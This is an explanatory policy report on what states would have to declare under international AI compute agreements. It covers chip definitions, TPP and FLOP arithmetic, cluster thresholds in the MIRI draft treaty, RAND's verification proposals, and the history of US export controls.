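# Defining what must be declared in international AI compute agreements

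## What does it mean to declare AI compute?

In arms control, a declaration is a formal report from a state to its treaty partners or an inspectorate about items or activities that the treaty names. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals and the plants that make them, and states under nuclear safeguards declare their nuclear material. To declare AI compute, a state would report which AI chips it holds, where they are, and which large computations its companies and agencies run on them. No international agreement in force requires this, so the literature consists of draft treaties, research on verification, and studies of older regimes that drafters borrow from.

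Compute appeals to drafters because inspectors can count it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier AI development takes thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain. Algorithms and data also determine how capable a system becomes, but they are much harder to count. A tally of chips or operations is therefore a proxy for what worries governments, which is what a finished system can do. Two systems trained with equal computing power can differ a good deal in capability.

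Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted what is probably the most detailed treaty text on the subject. MIRI, a US organisation, regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival, and the draft would halt progress toward it, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Many people reject a halt, and the rival plans the paper lists include licensing, a joint international project, and racing ahead while slowing opponents. A milder treaty could reuse much of the drafting but would need its own numerical limits.

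### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual reference model, although newer chips are faster. Developers connect thousands of such chips with fast network links to form a cluster, so they can work on one task. The cluster is housed in a data centre, which supplies power and cooling. One site may hold several clusters, and a cluster may span several buildings.

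Most proposals focus on the training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's weights (hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers) to fit the training data. After training, the developer runs the model to answer requests, which is called inference. Because both can use the same chips, inspectors under the MIRI draft would first determine whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one.

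Two units in this field have nearly identical names. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The H100 has a nominal speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each number. Analysts compare other chips with that speed and express the result in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100, at about 312 trillion FLOP/s, counts as roughly a third of an H100-equivalent.

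Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) and gets 40 percent of their nominal speed out of them, a plausible share, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The total comes to

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer with 100 such chips reaches the same total in 300 days. A limit on speed could miss this smaller cluster while catching the larger one. A limit on the total covers both, but only if somebody tracks the smaller cluster's use for ten months. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the 1,000 chips roughly four months.

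### Declaring, monitoring and prohibiting

An agreement may require states to declare some things and open some to monitoring, and it may prohibit others altogether. Each of these rules may have a different scope. To declare a cluster, a state reports that it exists and describes it. If the agreement also provides for monitoring, inspectors or devices they trust track how the cluster is used over time.

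The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents would be allowed only in monitored facilities. MIRI's summary lists mandatory reporting as one of several ways to find existing chips, along with intelligence gathering, supply-chain tracking and inspections. A less ambitious treaty could require only declarations.

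If an agreement bans runs above a certain amount of compute, the threshold for declaring runs must be well below the ban. Suppose states banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and asked for declarations only above that same level. The only runs anyone would have to declare would be banned ones, and treaty partners would learn nothing about a run that stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about the clusters on which a banned run could start the following week.

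Lowering the threshold brings in more universities and ordinary firms, along with more commercial secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors at the research organisation RAND, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller activities. The MIRI limit for unmonitored hardware is lower by a factor of a hundred or more. Much of the difference comes from the proposals' aims. Baker and colleagues want to make rules on frontier development and mass deployment checkable, whatever those rules turn out to be. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI capabilities from advancing, and they expect better algorithms to make models more capable at any given training scale.

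A duty to declare also matters when inspectors cannot prove that anyone broke a ban. Baker and colleagues observe that a violator may refuse to cooperate with verification, and that an agreement can define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. A missing declaration would work the same way. Treaty partners would need to show only that a cluster existed and that its owner state had not reported it, not what it computed.

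### What a state can declare

Chips are the smallest unit a state can declare. A national inventory by model and number gives treaty partners a ceiling on the state's computing capacity, which they can check against manufacturers' sales. It does not show whether the chips are in one building or spread across a thousand offices, or whether they are plugged in. A list of clusters provides some of this information. An analyst who knows how many chips work together, and how fast the links between them are, can estimate how long a run of a given size would take. However, operators can rewire a cluster, so the list describes the hardware only on a particular date.

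Sites are easier to check from outside because a large data centre needs a building, a grid connection and cooling, but Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods. An address and a power rating also don't show what the chips inside are computing. Some of that work may have nothing to do with AI, and inspectors need a way to confirm this without reading every customer's files.

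A declaration of training runs comes closest to what a treaty on AI development is about. The state would report, for example, each run's total FLOP, dates, cluster and kind of model. Such a report is hard to check because the chips are used for other work once a run has ended. The evidence that could settle a dispute (the model, its training data and the code) is also what developers least want rivals to see, so Baker and colleagues prefer self-reporting through technologies that keep this information confidential. A list of training runs also omits inference, so a state could report every run truthfully without revealing how many copies of the finished models it operates, or for whom.

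### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete, a distinction that nuclear inspectors also draw. A state files an incorrect declaration if it reports that its cluster trained a weather model when the cluster trained a language model. If it describes that cluster accurately but omits a second one, the declaration is incomplete, and even a thorough inspection of the first cluster may not reveal the omission.

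Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules in much the same way, into checks on declared uses of compute and a search for undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors must verify that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a test of whether a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. For undeclared uses, inspectors must establish that operators can account for the computing done in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden other data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. These categories match the nuclear terms closely but not exactly, because a state may accurately declare a model that fails the required test. The check on a model's properties therefore concerns compliance more than correctness.

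If a declared data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of nominal speed, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator's declared runs add up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the computing is unexplained. The operator may have hidden a run, or the chips may have averaged 26 percent of nominal speed, in which case nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate the expected total, but they list determining the best utilisation a given workload can reach, and the corresponding power draw, as an open research problem. Duplicated operations further complicate the accounting.

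A hidden data centre provides no declared total to start from. The paper describes six layers of verification that together could cover declared and undeclared uses: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Its authors conclude that each layer, in its full form, could verify compliance by itself. Most of the technology and institutions this would require do not exist yet, and the conclusion rests on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, without formal peer review. They expect the chip and sensor methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how effective the three methods that rely on people would be. If states signed a treaty tomorrow, the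 search for undeclared compute would probably rely on informants and intelligence agencies, which need comparatively little preparation.

Verification also cannot fix a badly chosen rule. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors proved that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, a separate analysis would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger.

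### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China, whose participation Scher and colleagues consider essential, have begun to talk about AI, but their talks have not reached compute declarations. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, and the quoted clauses contain no obligation to report chips, clusters or training runs.

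Even a duty to warn needs a defined scope. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment-fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added a second subject when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

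Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but none of the news reports cited here mentions a duty to declare compute. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Xinhua account published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither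 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Declarations are meant to disclose information, so a state that believes it is ahead may think it has more to lose from them. Meanwhile, the United States has continued to control chips unilaterally. A US rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing's account of the talks left out chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

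Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues likewise write that the political will for the agreement they drafted does not exist. They argue that drafting it is still useful because leaders who change their minds will need measures ready to negotiate. Baker and colleagues argue that a shock could change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in the United States and the Soviet Union.

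## Which chips should count?

Almost every modern processor, including the one in a phone, can run some AI software. An agreement therefore needs a rule that separates the chips a state must declare from the billions it may ignore. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track. They analyze only AI accelerators (purpose-built AI chips) and leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to further research. Even this narrow class is large. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

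### Purpose, process and named models

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define AI chips as integrated circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", whether for training or inference. But the graphics processing unit (GPU), now the standard AI chip, was first made for video games, so a designer's intentions are a poor guide to how buyers will use a chip. The draft allows for this by stating that the class may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. With that addition, the definition no longer depends on what a chip was designed for, and the draft does not specify how well a repurposed chip must perform AI computations. A note in the text leaves a more precise definition to an unwritten annex.

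The draft also defines a wider class, "advanced computer chips", as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Manufacturers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and 28-nanometre chips have been in mass production for well over a decade. A declaration rule that used only this definition would cover most laptops and phones and many cars.

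Manufacturing process has one advantage over purpose as a criterion, since nobody can change how a chip was made after it leaves the factory. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there before sale. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. They expect this concentration to help inspectors less if dangerous AI comes to need less computing, because simpler factories would then suffice and a state could hide one more easily.

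The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presumes from how certain advanced logic chips are made that they belong to its most tightly controlled class for export. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package and test them. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption, for example by showing that an approved company designed the chip, according to a later rule from the bureau (2026). An agreement could similarly count every advanced chip unless its maker showed that it was unsuitable for AI. That would spare inspectors from proving what an unfamiliar design can do, but it could burden firms with no part in AI. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that, under the latest version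 of the US presumption, designers based in Israel, among other places, cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approval.

A list of named models would be the simplest rule to apply, because an inspector could check a chip's label against it. But the list would need an entry for each new product, and a maker could sell nearly the same chip under another name. Lists work better for products that contain a controlled chip. US rules issued in 2022 covered any item "identified elsewhere" that reached the chip limits, and exporters complained that they could not tell which of their goods this included. One company estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of components, other goods, software and technologies, each of which someone had to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced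 the phrase with new paragraphs in nine existing product categories, such as digital computers and encryption equipment.

### Measuring a chip's speed

Performance limits avoid both intentions and brand names. The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2023 after companies pointed out that its earlier instructions allowed several ways of calculating a chip's speed. Scher and colleagues use the same measure:

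TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The H100's 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic are therefore 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, and its TPP is

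2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying by bit length stops designers from gaining an advantage by switching to shorter numbers, because a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. Scher and colleagues also specify "non-sparse" operations. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise the resulting higher speed. Without this rule, two honest declarations of the same chip could differ by a factor of two.

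TPP is a chip's theoretical peak performance. It doesn't account for how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange results with other chips, and a delay in either can leave the arithmetic units idle.

Buyers can also get around a limit on TPP alone by using more chips. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,600 have about the same combined arithmetic speed as one H100, yet each is far below a limit of, say, 4,800. The bureau responded with a test of performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It wrote that the test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips to match the restricted ones. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.4. Spreading the same circuits over 1,000 square millimetres would lower the density to 1.6, but each chip would use four times as much silicon.

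### How chipmakers responded to US limits

Export controls provide the best evidence of how companies respond when a government sets a numerical threshold for their products. The first US rule on AI chips, from October 2022, applied to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that it could sell in China without a licence. They had slower links but kept nearly all the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that chips the rule did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

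The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test in favour of performance density, a change that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) lists first among its key points. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits:

| Class of chip | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful (entry 3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful (entry 3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
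| Less powerful (entry 3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful (entry 3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), 4 percent above the top threshold. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed, so the new rule covered it. The H800 exceeded the threshold by a factor of three.

The bureau created something close to a declaration for the less powerful class. Exporters could send these chips to China without a licence if they notified the bureau beforehand and it raised no objection within 25 days. The bureau said it wanted to evaluate the chips' security risk. A treaty could likewise require full details of the fastest chips and a simple notice for the next class down.

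Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It has much lower arithmetic speed than the H100, but its memory is at least as fast, which makes it useful for running finished models. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. China's Cyberspace Administration then barred Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. By this point, where the H20 could be sold depended very little on the published limits.

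In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes it as significantly faster than the H20 and fully capable of training modern large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold at which a chip becomes controlled. A treaty might similarly set one threshold for the chips states must declare and a higher one for those they restrict.

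The January rule also shows how a government can check a chip's specifications. Applicants must report TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with the processor, and peak power use, and explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample from each shipment. Treaty inspectors could check each declared model the same way, although both sides would have to trust the laboratory.

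The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. It still defines covered chips by entry 3A090, and computers that contain them by the matching entry 4A090, but adds a test of how the chips are used. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 758 H100s). The limit applies wherever the data centre is, and chips already installed abroad can come under it if their use changes. The rule also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the approximately 40 countries for which shipments already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion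 Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

Over these four years, Nvidia repeatedly reduced whatever the rule measured and left the rest of the chip largely unchanged. It slowed the links when the test included link speed, and after the test shifted to arithmetic, it cut arithmetic performance but kept the memory fast. The bureau then had to choose between extending the rule and accepting the new chip.

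How far this carries over to declarations is uncertain. An export control can shut a company out of a whole market, while a duty to declare mostly means paperwork and some loss of privacy for its customers, so commercial designers would have less reason to design chips that avoid it. The incentive would return if declared chips also faced inspections or limits on use. A government that wanted unreported capacity could also order chips just under the threshold from its own manufacturers, and unlike Nvidia it would not need to advertise them.

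### Gaming cards, inference chips and supercomputers

Consumer graphics cards and data-centre chips perform much the same arithmetic. The best gaming cards come within a factor of ten of an H100's speed but have less memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, while the H100 has 80. The 2023 US rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The bureau added the exemption to keep its new limits from covering more and more consumer products as chips improved. Exporters could send a gaming chip above 4,800 to China if they notified the bureau.

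This use of purpose is more cautious than MIRI's, because how a maker describes its product matters only below a fixed speed. It still leaves a gap, because a buyer can install exempt gaming cards in a data centre, and under a treaty the owner would have no reason to report them.

The two approaches treat desktop AI machines differently. Manufacturers sell these computers to researchers and programmers who want to run or adjust models at their desks. Many use chips with a TPP below 4,800, which the US rule exempts if their maker does not design or market them for data centres. The MIRI definition counts them as AI chips at any speed because they are made for AI.

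Some companies make chips only for inference. A chip running a language model must read the model's weights from memory again for each small piece of text it produces, so its speed depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second can read them at most 65 times a second, however fast its arithmetic units are. TPP measures only arithmetic speed, so it will underrate a chip like the H20 for inference. A limit on memory bandwidth would cover the H20, but would also cover processors that scientists use to search databases or simulate fluids.

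Whether states should declare inference chips depends on what the agreement is for. If states only want to know who could train a frontier model, declarations can leave out chips that cannot train one. If they want to know how many copies of a model a country can run, inference chips may matter more than the rest. Inference chips can also help with training, which makes "inference-only" a difficult label to rely on. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Inference chips can produce the attempts while other hardware updates the weights.

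Supercomputers that forecast weather or model nuclear reactions often use the same GPUs as AI clusters. Their owners can switch to training a language model by loading different software, so an exemption based on purpose would depend on their promise not to. TPP can also overstate how well a scientific chip performs at AI. Scientists often need 64-bit numbers, and a chip that performs 50 trillion 64-bit operations a second scores 3,200, the same as one that performs 200 trillion 16-bit operations. If the first chip gains little speed from the shorter numbers used in AI, it will be much worse at AI than the second.

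An exemption can also depend on what the chips are used for. The November 2026 data-centre rule does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A treaty could exempt weather forecasting in the same way. Inspectors would then have to check how the chips are used as well as the hardware, which is much harder.

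### Counting capacity instead of chips

Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from others, and they try to make the line matter less. Under their draft, a state must declare any cluster whose chips could train or run AI and have a combined TPP above 16 H100-equivalents. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", with no exception for scientific ones.

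A household with one graphics card that has a quarter of an H100's TPP has nothing to report, and neither does a design studio with 60 of them. A company that puts 1,000 of these cards in a warehouse has 250 H100-equivalents and must declare them, even if the cards are sold for gaming. The method also covers some harmless owners. The draft treats chips in the same place as a cluster, so a gaming centre with 70 of these cards would have to register with an international inspectorate.

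Adding up capacity requires a fixed value for the unit. An earlier version of the text, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rounds the H100's speed to 990 trillion operations a second and its TPP to 15,840. This differs from the later figure by only 0.1 percent, but two states using different versions could disagree about a cluster built exactly at the limit. The later version also counts the cluster's memory.

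The draft treaty still needs a definition of an AI chip, because some of its duties apply to individual chips rather than to a cluster's total capacity. It requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and approval before they move. Read literally, this could cover the sale of a single gaming card if graphics processors count as AI chips. Broken and surplus AI chips also count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, so someone must decide which discarded hardware needs a certificate.

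The technical body would propose the missing definitions. Scher and colleagues defend leaving such details out of the main text by citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of nuclear inspections to later agreements between each country and the inspectorate. But a government deciding whether to sign would not know which of its companies had to report. Under the draft's rules, the United States and China could each veto a proposed definition. If they disagreed about graphics cards after signing, the agreement would have no precise rule for them. An interim definition in the treaty itself, even a crude TPP figure, would reduce that risk.

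Each way of drawing the line has its own errors:

| Definition | Likely to miss | Likely to catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Gaming cards that buyers use for AI | Small AI chips in cameras and phones |
| Manufacturing process | Usable chips from older factories, if the line is strict | Most phone and laptop processors, if the line is loose |
| TPP | Many slow chips working together; inference chips with fast memory | Fast gaming cards and some scientific chips |
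| Performance density | Large chips with part of their arithmetic disabled | Small, efficient chips, unless a minimum TPP also applies |
| Memory size and bandwidth | Fast chips with little memory, which can still train small models | Chips for databases and simulations |
| Named list | New, renamed or custom-made models | Obsolete models that nobody removes |
| Capacity of the cluster | Chips scattered across many small sites | Animation studios, gaming centres and scientific machines |

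Several of these errors offset one another, so drafters would probably do best to combine definitions. Factories could report every chip made on an advanced process, which would give inspectors a count before the chips dispersed. Owners would then declare their chips only when the combined TPP passed a set level, and a list of agreed scores for common models would spare most of them the calculation. A state could still build up capacity from chips that its owners never had to report, but it would have to keep them in small groups or hide chips that factories had already reported.

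## How large must a cluster be before it is declared?

An agreement that adds up computing capacity must set the total above which a cluster has to be declared. Existing proposals differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Under the MIRI draft, states would declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000 in 2025. A 2023 US executive order set its cluster threshold at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $3 billion at the same price per chip. Baker and colleagues propose a threshold between these two, at "thousands" of chips.

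### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft requires states to declare any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of AI chips that exceeds either of two limits. One is the combined speed of 16 H100s, a TPP of 253,184. The other is their combined memory, 1,280 gigabytes, counting only the fast memory attached to the AI chips. Scher and colleagues think speed matters more than memory for training. They added the memory limit to prevent developers from spreading an illegal training run over many small sites, since each site needs enough memory to hold the part of the model it works on.

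Both limits apply only to totals above the stated figure. Two standard servers with eight H100s each therefore escape, and a third server in the same building brings all 24 chips under the rule. Manufacturers' published speeds and memory sizes give these results for other hardware:

| Hardware in one place | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 | No, exactly at both limits |
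| 10 H200s | 10 | 1,410 | Yes, by memory |
| 60 gaming cards, each with a quarter of an H100's speed and 32 GB | 15 | 1,920 | Yes, by memory |
| 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 | 1,024 | Yes, by speed |
| 7 chips from an Nvidia GB200 rack | 18 | 1,302 | Yes, by both |
| A full GB200 rack (72 chips) | 182 | about 13,400 | Yes, by both |

The GB200 rack is a single cabinet, and a tenth of its chips are enough to exceed the limit. Anyone who buys current data-centre hardware by the rack would have to declare it.

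The memory limit lowers the threshold considerably for some owners. A design studio with 60 gaming cards is under the speed limit but would have to declare them if each had 32 gigabytes of memory. The draft does not specify how to treat desktop computers whose processors share one pool of memory. Apple has sold a model with 512 gigabytes, and three of them would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit if the whole pool counted. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues restate the definition without the memory limit, so a negotiator would have to ask them which version they want.

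The draft then says when separate chips belong together. They form a cluster if any of these conditions holds:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

The definition does not mention ownership, so two tenants of an office block with ten H100s each would jointly have a covered cluster, even if no cable connects their servers, and they might not know it. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The last condition covers chips that cooperate over slower links, but to apply it inspectors would have to know how the owner uses the chips.

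The definition's wording is too broad because it applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limits. Read literally, it covers any 17 H100s in a country, however far apart, which makes the conditions about links and buildings redundant. This cannot be the intended meaning, because another article allows smaller stocks of chips to stay outside declared facilities. A final text should apply the conditions to every set of chips.

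### Link speed as a criterion

Link speed looks useful because training and inference produce very different amounts of traffic. Copies of a model that train together must repeatedly exchange updates to the weights, while copies that answer users' requests don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers on average, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second that inference sent. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, supervised the project.

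One gigabyte per second is 8 gigabits per second, so even the training traffic in this test was well below the draft's limit of 25. Larger models exchange more data, and four chips are too few to show where to set a limit for large clusters. The test is some evidence that inspectors could tell training from inference on a cluster they already know about, but it is weaker evidence that link speed can determine which clusters a state must declare.

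Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limits of their study. They used small models and ordinary Ethernet links, whereas commercial services often spread one model across dozens of chips. Loading a model onto the chips briefly pushed traffic above their proposed cap of 1 megabyte per second. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and because it ran as software on the owner's machines, the owner could easily falsify the results. They did not test non-AI work such as weather simulation, or reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference and may need little communication.

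### What the register must contain

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to give the treaty's technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register must list the location, type, quantity and interconnects of all AI chips in those clusters, along with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". The state must update it at least every 90 days.

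Serial numbers would let inspectors match a chip with factory and sales records, and notice if a state listed the same chip at two sites. The draft does not require the owner's name, the site's power supply or a description of the work the chips do. Power supply would be a useful addition, because inspectors could compare it with the declared number of chips.

Updates every 90 days are slow compared with training. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a new cluster of about 130 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, between updates. A cluster of 1,000 could do so in less than two weeks. The register therefore depends on the separate duty to announce chip transfers 14 days ahead, and it will not reveal a cluster whose owner moved the chips in secret.

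### From cluster size to run size

The cluster threshold determines how large a training run can become on hardware that nobody has declared:

largest undeclared run = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time.

For utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in practice, Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. They also assume that developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s then perform

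16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate they need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues accept that small teams could use undeclared chips to cross the lower limit, but crossing the upper one this way would be "somewhat impractical". Their cluster threshold therefore supports the ban on large runs by making violations on undeclared hardware very slow.

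Lower-precision arithmetic weakens this protection. The draft measures a cluster by its TPP, which does not rise when a chip does more operations on proportionally shorter numbers. But it measures a training run by the number of operations in the format the developer used, if that number is higher than the 16-bit equivalent. Six GB200 chips are just under both cluster limits. In 4-bit arithmetic each can perform about 10,000 trillion operations per second, so at 50 percent utilisation the six would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in around 13 months instead of two years. Four-bit operations are less precise, so the resulting model might not be as good, but the run would count as the same size under the draft.

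One reader of the draft objected that 16 chips is too low. The reader took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the size of the largest training runs so far and gave each H100 a round 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 of them would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

which is about 1,980 years. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so the agreement could allow larger clusters. If better algorithms reduced the computing needed by a factor of ten, and the aim was to keep a present-day frontier model 50 years out of reach, the limit could be about 64 H100s.

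The drafters replied that their limit for a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times lower than the reader's figure, and that the calculation should use 8-bit speeds. With both changes, 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months. So the dispute is mostly about how large a training run the agreement should allow. Someone who would allow runs of 10²⁶ FLOP has little reason to make a laboratory declare 17 chips. The reader's allowance for progress also looks small for a period of 50 years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, and at that pace it falls tenfold in just over two years. Their draft would restrict the research behind this trend, so the right allowance depends on how well that restriction works.

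### Higher thresholds

Baker and colleagues' definition requires thousands of chips under one controller, though the chips may be in many locations. The definition sets the scope of a verification study rather than a treaty threshold, and they chose it to keep pace with frontier AI development. They avoid defining it by today's leading chips because hardware now used in data centres may later be used in consumer products. They add that an even higher limit, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical.

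US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, asked companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same figure in a reporting rule it proposed in 2024. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes triggering reporting requirements as one use of compute thresholds. It takes about 101,000 H100 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision but half as many at 8-bit, so a treaty that copied this figure would also have to specify the precision.

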